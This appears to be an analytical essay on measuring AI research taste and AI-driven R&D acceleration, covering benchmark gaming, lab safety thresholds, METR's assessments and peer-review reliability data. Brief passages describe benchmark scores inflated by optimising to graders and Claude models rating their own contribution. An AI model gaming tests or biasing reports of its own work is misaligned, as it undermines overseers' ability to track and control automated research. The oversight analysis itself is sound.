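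Sourbut does grant that some principles of good exploration carry over between fields, and that people differ in how easily they pick up taste in a new one. Researchers could therefore still measure something general by giving people and AI systems an unfamiliar kind of problem and tracking how quickly their choices improve.

### A published measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people make it a target. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies this to AI systems that do AI research. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practice, and that a benchmark lets it practice only a stand-in for the real skill. An AI improving itself in isolation would then seem to approach superintelligence while only getting better at tests.

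Reed's main example is SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software projects. By Reed's account, the projects' own maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The board game Dominion is a closer parallel to taste. Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for it but isn't great at playing it, and Reed blames training that rewards advice for looking good rather than for winning. A research proposal can likewise impress a panel of experts and still fail.

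Choosing the best of several models can inflate a taste score even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose that half the variance in the score is skill and half is noise, and a company builds 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the top score. That version will score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, but only half of its lead will be skill. A milestone also gives the company a reason to prefer a particular result. It may want a high score so it can announce that its AI has matched the best human researchers, or a low one if crossing the threshold would oblige it to adopt expensive safeguards.

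How much a measure degrades when it becomes a target depends on what it rewards. Reed treats coding as an exception to the shortage of practice material, because with code the text is the task itself. Much of AI research has a similar advantage, since an AI company can run an experiment in its own data center and see whether the model improved. If a test uses fresh problems and scores actual results, an AI trained to do well on it has to learn to choose better experiments, which is the skill the test is meant to measure. Goodhart's law is a much bigger problem for judges' ratings and fixed sets of published tasks. But even a well-designed test of experiment selection could mislead if a company used it as a target and then treated the score as evidence about problem selection.

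### What the skeptics should expect to see

Some people will have much better records than others whether or not the skeptics are right, so the careers of famous scientists can't settle the dispute. Changes of circumstance are more informative. If taste is a single lasting quantity, researchers who choose well on one kind of problem should also choose well on another, and should keep most of their advantage after moving to a lab with fewer good ideas. Skeptics predict that the researchers' rankings will change a lot after such changes. They also expect an AI trained on last year's experiments to choose noticeably worse on this year's problems, even if it codes as well as ever.

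Lotteries offer another way to test how much luck matters. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes growing interest in using reviews to set each candidate's chance of acceptance and then selecting at random, partly because evaluations can be arbitrary and outcomes hard to predict. If luck dominates, a team that drew lots among its plausible ideas would do almost as well as one that followed its best researcher, whereas it should fall well behind if the AI Futures Project's figures are right.

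The argument about targets also implies that once a benchmark of taste becomes well known, models' scores on its published problems should rise faster than their scores on new problems of the same kind. If both rise about equally fast, the models are learning something more general than the test.

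## The view that milestones should track research speed instead

Forecasters and skeptics disagree about whether taste is a lasting trait, but both care about it because an AI with good taste would speed up AI progress. A third view is that we should measure the speed itself. If AI doubles the pace of progress, most of the consequences are the same whether it chose better experiments or wrote the code sooner.

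### What a progress multiplier measures

The natural unit is the AI Futures Project's progress multiplier:

M = (rate of improvement with AI) / (rate of improvement without AI)

In the project's model, research effort is taste times experiment throughput. M is therefore 2 whether AI doubles taste, doubles throughput, or raises each by about 41%. Evaluators who use M don't have to agree on what taste is or put people and AI systems on one scale.

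A speed milestone also covers kinds of progress that a taste milestone would miss. Clark argues in *Automating AI Research* that even a fairly uncreative AI could keep improving itself by doing the engineering, though more slowly than one with new ideas. Research may also speed up a lot while people still make the main decisions. In May 2026, METR criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated.

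AI's effect on research speed is hard to measure because no company runs a second copy of itself without AI. Evaluators instead compare a company's current speed with its past speed, then estimate how much of the change AI caused. Skeptics of measuring research taste raise the same problem about rejected projects, whose results nobody sees.

### Speed and taste in the companies' safety frameworks

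Anthropic's current threshold is based on speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as setting two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

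The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used both speed and comparisons with human researchers. Its "High" level compared the model's effect to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could reach the "Critical" level by being a superhuman research scientist, or by cutting the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. The framework called the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one.

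Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had both kinds of threshold in its 2025 versions. One level required AI progress to be substantially faster than it had been historically, and another required a system that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

None of these thresholds mentions research taste. Those that compare AI with researchers require it implicitly, since an AI couldn't replace a whole team without choosing experiments, but a speed threshold doesn't require it.

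### What the companies measure

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Using its own models' ratings of the work, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

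The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure research speed. Suppose the 26% refers to hours people would otherwise have worked, Claude's part now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times faster. The true figure could be lower because people still supervise Claude's work, or higher because Claude also helps with the other 74%. Claude models also judged how much Claude contributed, which may have biased the estimate.

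By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort in its research organization for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. An agent's day is probably worth less than a researcher's, because people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also saw fewer posts in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, which suggests that agents are removing a source of delay. But it expects the pace of overall progress to rise less than these activity measures.

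Companies also ask their staff how much faster they work with AI. METR (2026) reports an average answer of about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, and advises a lot of caution about such figures. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

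Even an accurate answer would need to be converted into a measure of overall progress, because researchers who work four times faster don't get four times the compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares several estimates of how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of overall progress. The table adds METR's estimate of 3.5. The last column shows how much overall progress would speed up under each estimate if researchers worked four times faster, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of their speed.

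| Whose estimate | Researcher speedup needed to double progress | Overall speedup if researchers work 4 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands its model | 8 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, as Redwood reads its claim | about 40 | 1.3 |

The same survey answer puts a company above a twofold threshold using METR's estimate and far below it using Anthropic's. Measuring research speed still requires a theory of how labor and compute combine, even though it avoids the need for a theory of taste.

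Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) proposes a more detailed record that lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Repeating the ratings would show whether automation is spreading through the whole job or only through the parts that benchmarks cover.

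Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It divided tasks that need taste more finely than the others, because people disagree about them. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training. Unlike a single speed figure, a list like this could show which research decisions people still make. But the fraction of tasks automated would be misleading if it gave every task equal weight, since a decision that takes an hour can determine what a team does for months.

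### Comparing agents and people by cost

METR's "expenditure horizon" compares AI with human researchers without asking staff for their impressions. It is the budget at which an AI agent working alone and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement on a problem. With a smaller budget the agent is the better buy, and with a larger one the human is. If a(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x dollars and a human improves the result by h per dollar, the horizon is the x at which

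a(x) = h × x

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR concluded from an AI judge's estimates and interviews with two prolific contributors that another 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work, at a cost of about $2,500.

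METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including computing costs, and had them start from the March 2026 record. When METR reran the solutions from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, it found that their apparent progress was only noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%. By METR's estimate of human costs, spending $10,000 on people would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

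The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be only $120 if 1% cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000. METR argues that the ranking of models is less sensitive to this estimate, which is roughly true, though GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at the lowest cost. Newer models have also come out since the test.

Taste probably affects the outcome, but the method doesn't isolate it. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran many of them inefficiently. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by adjusting settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". This looks like poor experiment selection, but METR blames its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to 32 processors. An evaluator who cares only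 about cost and speed doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

An expenditure horizon could provide a milestone without a separate taste score. METR says that if agents achieved more than people at every budget across frontier AI research, this would count as automated research by many definitions. However, the method works best where progress is steady and easy to check, and it doesn't cover people and agents working together. It also doesn't measure problem selection, because the problem is given in advance.

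### Why a doubling of speed is hard to attribute

The fullest attempt to measure a company's research speed so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts partly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

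That interval excludes the possibility of no acceleration, but it extends well above and below Anthropic's threshold of 2. Estimates also depend on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the measured speed could miss improvements in the open-ended work that requires research taste.

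Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder still. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and uses a model in which

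software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labor and research compute both double, progress doubles. Doubling labor alone would multiply progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. That 46% gain is slightly under half of the full increase, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

Whether that share is the right one depends on what it is used for. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then in one sense AI caused the whole speedup. But a regulator deciding whether to limit research compute needs to know how much of the speedup would disappear without the extra compute. Anthropic's threshold excludes acceleration that comes from compute, so the company must decide how to treat this case before it can apply the threshold.

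Under a second rival explanation, AI help contributed much less to the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that speedup. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably affected the acceleration in late 2025.

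Pretraining loss could help test this explanation. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so it wouldn't reflect a gain that came only from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December in response to OpenAI's. If loss also began to fall faster in late 2025, reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, but the cause could still be compute or a human idea rather than AI help.

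The estimated progress multiplier depends heavily on how these disputes are resolved. For the same doubling of speed, it could be about 1.7 (the AI Futures Project's calculation), about 1.5 if research compute grew as fast as labor, or close to 1 if nostalgebraist is right.

### Speed is a late signal, and companies control the evidence

METR calls acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", because evaluators see it only once a model has the new capabilities. They also need several models to establish a new trend. Suppose a company's models used to gain one point a year on an index and now gain two, a new model arrives every two months, and scores typically differ from the trend by a quarter of a point. Even if evaluators know the old rate exactly, the 95% margin of error on the new rate doesn't drop below one point a year until the fifth model, eight months after the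 first. By then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in sixteen months.

The benchmarks may also stop working. Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The delay has already mattered at Anthropic. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*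 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Around the same time, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already met it.

Outsiders can't settle such a disagreement without internal data. Anthropic itself says no one can tell from public benchmarks how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says the available evidence depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. METR got unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that evidence could help other developers. Midway through METR's work,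 Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its assessments. But METR needs the companies' permission to carry them out, and has acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticizes redactions. An outside evaluator could test any released model's research taste without seeing the company's staffing or compute records.

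### Whether a test of taste could warn earlier

A taste test might show that an AI can choose good experiments before the company has reorganized its research to use it. The test would be a leading indicator, provided that the score predicts faster research.

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study of which test results would make people expect AI progress to accelerate. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on general forecasting questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

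The forecasters then answered again, assuming various results. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which closed most of the gap. If AI only beat people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, an existing AI research benchmark, neither group changed its forecast much, because many of them already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

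The result that most clearly changed the superforecasters' forecasts would depend partly on taste, because a month-long open-ended project requires many choices about which experiments to run. One participant noted that RE-Bench doesn't seem to capture novelty or open-ended planning well. This is some support for testing taste even if we ultimately care about speed, but it is weak because there were only 18 forecasters, the experts' median hardly changed, and a month-long project also tests implementation.

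Anthropic's test of next steps in real research sessions is a more direct example. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score against the human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. That was months before METR began its assessment, so a test of research judgment can produce a number sooner than a measurement of research speed. But the score rose during the same period as the acceleration METR later measured, so it doesn't show that taste improves before research speeds up. The test also used moments when the human had taken a detour, which made the human easier to beat than usual.

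## Whether experts agree about which research is better

A test of research taste that treats expert opinion as the correct answer works only if experts largely agree. Conferences and research funders have the best evidence on how often experts disagree, because they collect several opinions on each of thousands of papers and proposals.

Reviewing differs somewhat from choosing experiments. Conference reviewers see a paper's results and also judge whether it is correct and clear. Grant reviewers read a plan and must guess what will come of it, which is closer to choosing a problem.

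### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether repeating its review process would produce the same decisions. In 2014, program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both committees covered every subject. Authors responded to each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did.

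*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions of two NeurIPS committees on the same 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43, or 25.9%. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%. People were surprised, however, that each committee rejected about half of the 43 or 44 papers the other had accepted. If NeurIPS had run its reviews again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The sample was small, and *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2015) estimates that between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers would have stayed the same.

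The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They gave each duplicated paper twice the usual number of reviewers, split the reviewers at random between the two copies, and didn't tell them a second copy existed. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted.

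To judge these figures, we need to know how often two committees would disagree if they decided at random. Suppose each accepts a fraction p of the papers. The first accepts a paper that the second rejects with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so

chance disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. They actually disagreed on 23.0%, which is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

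The apparent improvement since 2014 comes from counting withdrawn papers as agreements. Beygelzimer and colleagues did this for 118 of the 882 papers, whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees accepted 26.2% and disagreed on 26.6%. Committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 38.7%. In 2014 the committees also accepted 26.2%, and they disagreed on 25.9%. Reviewing was therefore about as noisy as before, even though submissions had grown more than fivefold.

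Not all of this disagreement is about taste, since one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. The 2021 chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. The area chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

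The experiment may also have overstated how much the committees disagreed, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who already liked their paper. This probably made little difference, since authors completely ignored the lower-scoring copy in only 50 cases, and only two of those papers were accepted.

*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates reviewing noise by simulating two committees from existing reviews at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation for 2021 matches the 23.0% disagreement rate that NeurIPS observed.

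### Stricter selection makes decisions more arbitrary

Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if NeurIPS had been more or less selective. They moved the acceptance threshold using area chairs' notes on which papers could go up or down a category. The strictest version accepts only papers a committee chose for a talk or a "spotlight".

| Papers accepted | Disagreement | Chance level | Accepted papers that the other committee rejects |
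|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 43% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 23.0% | 35.1% | 51% |
| 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 63% |
| 3.1% (talks and spotlights) | 5.4% | 5.9% | 89% |

As the conference gets stricter, agreement between the two committees gets worse relative to chance. The raw disagreement rate still falls, but only because both committees reject nearly everything. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and spotlights and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common.

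Agreement falls as committees become more selective, even if the reviewers are equally good at every threshold. A paper usually needs lucky reviews as well as merit to reach the top 3%, and a second committee's reviews are unlikely to be as lucky. Suppose the two committees' scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.58, about the value in 2021. If each committee accepts half of the papers, the second will accept about 70% of the first one's choices. The figure drops to 53% if each accepts a quarter, 38% if each accepts a tenth, and 25% if each accepts 3%. The real committees agreed on even fewer of their top papers, perhaps because they also considered how many people each paper would interest.

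Grant reviewers also agree least about the best applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application in 81–82% of cases when it was one of the weaker ones, but in only 33–35% when it was one of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

This is a problem for the superhuman AI researcher milestone, which requires taste as good as the top human researcher's. A test based on expert opinion would require experts to distinguish excellent choices from good ones, which is where their judgments are least repeatable.

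### How much one reviewer's score tells us

Committees average several opinions, so their decisions are more consistent than a single reviewer's. Cortes and Lawrence modeled each 2014 score as a sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). Once they corrected for harshness, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. Harshness accounted for only 9% of the total variance, so asking reviewers to compare papers instead of scoring them would remove little of the noise.

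In this model, two reviewers' corrected scores correlate at 0.50, which is probably too high for reviewers working independently. If reviewers' personal opinions were independent, averages of three reviewers would correlate at 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation also predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first accepted. The 2014 result of about 50% was within the margin of error, but the much larger 2021 experiment gave 49%. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the papers, so some of their agreement about quality reflects opinions that only their committee holds.

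The 2021 scores from before the discussion give a better estimate. If single reviewers' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, the averages of two groups of n reviewers correlate at

R = n·r / [1 + (n − 1)·r]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575, so with three reviewers each, r is about 0.31.

Two such reviewers would agree on which of two random papers is better about 60% of the time, according to the earlier model's formula for pairwise accuracy. Even a judge who knew the average rating that infinitely many reviewers would give each paper could match one reviewer's preference only 69% of the time. So an AI with excellent taste could still get almost a third of the answers "wrong" on a benchmark that treats a single expert's choices as correct.

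People who know the work well might agree more than reviewers, who read quickly and often outside their specialty. NeurIPS tested this in 2021 by asking authors to rank their own submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that coauthors of the same papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. I'd expect two reviewers to disagree more often, but this is still far from a shared standard.

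### Grant reviewers and the missing weak applications

The most pessimistic result comes from a study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques, and an application's evaluation seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

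Part of the problem was how reviewers used the scale. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in converting the number of weaknesses into a score, but the conversion differed between reviewers.

The agreement statistic was inter-rater reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It equals the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores. The 83 ratings gave an estimate of 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

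Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) replied in *When zero may not be zero* that Pier and colleagues had tested reviewers only on good applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, which put them in roughly the top 18%. Restricting the range of quality in this way lowers reliability, because most of the remaining variation in scores is error. When Erosheva and colleagues analyzed 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality, they found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. For 72 applications to another review body, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64.

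They also showed that the estimate for the NIH fell to zero when they kept only about the top two thirds of applications. But they chose the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they were measuring. This exaggerates the effect because it makes the remaining applications' average scores more alike without reducing the disagreement among each application's reviewers.

In Pier and colleagues' study, other reviewers had selected the applications, so range restriction should have been milder. In a normal model, if a separate panel as reliable as three NIH reviewers picks the top 18% of applications, the variance in true quality falls by about half, and the reliability of one new reviewer falls from 0.34 to about 0.2. With only 25 applications, a true reliability of 0.2 would give an estimate of zero about one time in twenty. Range restriction explains much of the result, but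 perhaps not all of it.

A larger experiment also found low but not zero agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 applications, with about 26 reviewers for each. The NIH had initially turned down half of the applications, so they varied more in quality than a set of first-time winners would. Three reviewers together had a reliability of only 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

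Reviewers may agree more in real NIH reviews than in these two studies because they know who the applicants are. Both Forscher's and Pier's teams replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, so reviewers couldn't rely on the applicants' reputations. Even then, Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, possibly because they counted publications and past grants. If reputation explains the difference, some of the extra agreement in real reviews has little to do with judging ideas.

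Studies of other funders have found better agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports high agreement on proposals for European research fellowships and training, even before the reviewers discussed them. Agreement depends on the funder and the range of applications, so no single figure describes how well experts agree about research.

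If some grant reviewers had much better taste than others, we might expect the weaker ones' scores to be consistently further from their colleagues' scores. In Hesselberg and colleagues' data, stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. This is only weak evidence against large, lasting differences in taste among grant reviewers, because a reviewer with unusually good taste may also disagree with colleagues who are wrong.

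### What averaging can recover

An average of many opinions can be accurate even if each one is mostly noise, so low agreement between individuals doesn't mean that nobody can judge research. Forscher and colleagues estimate that using 12 reviewers would raise the reliability of NIH scores from 0.2 to 0.5. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 6 to 15 reviewers at the levels of agreement in several earlier studies. That many reviewers would be expensive for a funder with thousands of applications, but affordable for a benchmark with a hundred questions.

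Averaging works this well only if the judges' errors are independent, and discussion can make them less so. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) had four panels score overlapping sets of applications before and after discussing them. Discussion raised average agreement within panels from 0.09 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but lowered agreement between panels from 0.23 to −0.05. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after discussion. An evaluator who wants to average expert opinions should therefore collect them before the experts talk to one another.

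Judges can also share a bias without meeting, if they all admire the same fashionable method or trust the same famous names. In the table below, any two judges' scores correlate at 0.34, as they do across the full range of NIH applications. The middle column shows the results if judges agree only because they can all see some of the true quality. The last column shows the results if half of their shared variance comes from a bias unrelated to quality.

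| Number of judges averaged | Correlation with true quality, no shared bias | Correlation with true quality, half of the common variance is bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.71 |

When judges share a bias, adding more of them soon stops helping much. AI judges could make this worse. An evaluator can cheaply generate a thousand reviews with the same model, but those reviews will probably share most of their biases, so they could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong.

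Measuring agreement more precisely wouldn't tell an evaluator whether experts agree on quality or on something else, because they would agree equally often in either case. To find out, the evaluator has to compare the experts' scores with what the research later achieved.

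## Whether reviewers' scores predict later impact

Reviewers' scores predict later impact, but only weakly, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same grants. Most of the evidence on grants comes from the NIH, because papers list the grants that funded them and researchers with access to the review records can trace what each grant produced. With conferences, unlike the NIH, we can also see what became of rejected work, because authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere.

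### Better-scored grants achieve more on average

Li and Agha's *Big names or big ideas* covers 137,215 R01 project grants, the NIH's main type of grant, awarded between 1980 and 2008. A panel gives each application a percentile score. A score of 5 puts it in the best 5% of those the panel reviewed that year, so lower is better. For each grant, Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited those papers.

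Scores could correlate with later impact even if reviewers had no skill at judging proposals. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, some fields cite more than others, and a panel could predict impact just by favoring famous applicants. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, then added controls for the applicant's past record. The table shows how much less a grant produced when its score was one standard deviation worse (about 10 points).

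| Grants compared | Citations | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | −18.6% | −14.6% |
| Same panel and year | −19.6% | −8.8% |
| Also similar publication records | −15.2% | −7.4% |
| Also similar careers, earlier grants, institutions and demographics | −14.8% | −7.3% |

About three quarters of the link between scores and citations remains after the controls, so panels seem to learn something from a proposal that isn't in the applicant's résumé. The link was about as strong for applicants who had never held an NIH grant. Scores also predicted the biggest successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% and 14% fewer patents.

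Panels were especially good at distinguishing between the applications they rated highest. Among grants scored 15 or better, each one-point improvement in score was associated with 2.9% more citations, compared with 1.6% in the whole sample. This seems to conflict with the evidence that individual reviewers agree least about the best applications. One possible explanation is that a panel's average is more reliable than one person's score. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests another, the Matthew effect, in which scientists who are already famous get more credit for the same work.

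### Why the same grants produced opposite headlines

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in this dataset that had scored 20 or better. The NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores, so the researchers wanted to know whether scores can rank applications that are already good. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no cited papers.

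They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that separated the two halves perfectly would give 1. The NIH's scores gave 0.54.

The two analyses agree much more than their titles suggest. In Fang and colleagues' sample, each point of worse score went with 9.6 fewer citations, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. A grant one standard deviation worse therefore had about 54 fewer citations, which is 18% of the 291 that the average grant in Li and Agha's data received. But citations vary enormously between grants, with a standard deviation of about 605. This gives

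correlation = 54/605 ≈ 0.09

share of variance explained = 0.09² ≈ 0.8%

Li and Agha emphasized the 18% difference in the average, and Fang and colleagues emphasized that scores explained less than 1% of the variation, but both figures describe the same relationship.

How much a correlation of 0.09 matters depends on the decision. A panel with that correlation would pick the more successful of two good grants only about 53% of the time, which is poor evidence of taste. But even such weak foresight is useful when choosing one idea from ten, because outcomes vary so much. In the earlier model of that choice, the gain over a random choice is 1.54 × ρ standard deviations, which here is about 84 citations, or nearly 30% of the average grant's total.

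Fang and colleagues went further and concluded that scores have no predictive ability between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, because grants at neighboring scores in this range didn't differ significantly. But with roughly 4,900 grants at each score, the difference between two neighbors has a standard error of about 12 citations. That is larger than the 9.6-citation difference they should have been looking for, so the test would usually miss a real trend. Li and Agha's results suggest that the signal is strongest at the very top, but not that it disappears after the first few points.

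Studies of heart and lung grants are more discouraging. A 2014 analysis by Danthi and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, found no correlation between scores and either publications or citations for 1,492 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. The smaller sample only partly explains this result, because a simple test on 1,492 grants would detect a true correlation of 0.09 about nine times in ten. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment (2015)* looked at 6,873 cardiovascular grants from the same institute and counted papers in the top 10% for citations on their topic. Better-scored grants produced modestly more of these papers, but the AUC was only 0.52.

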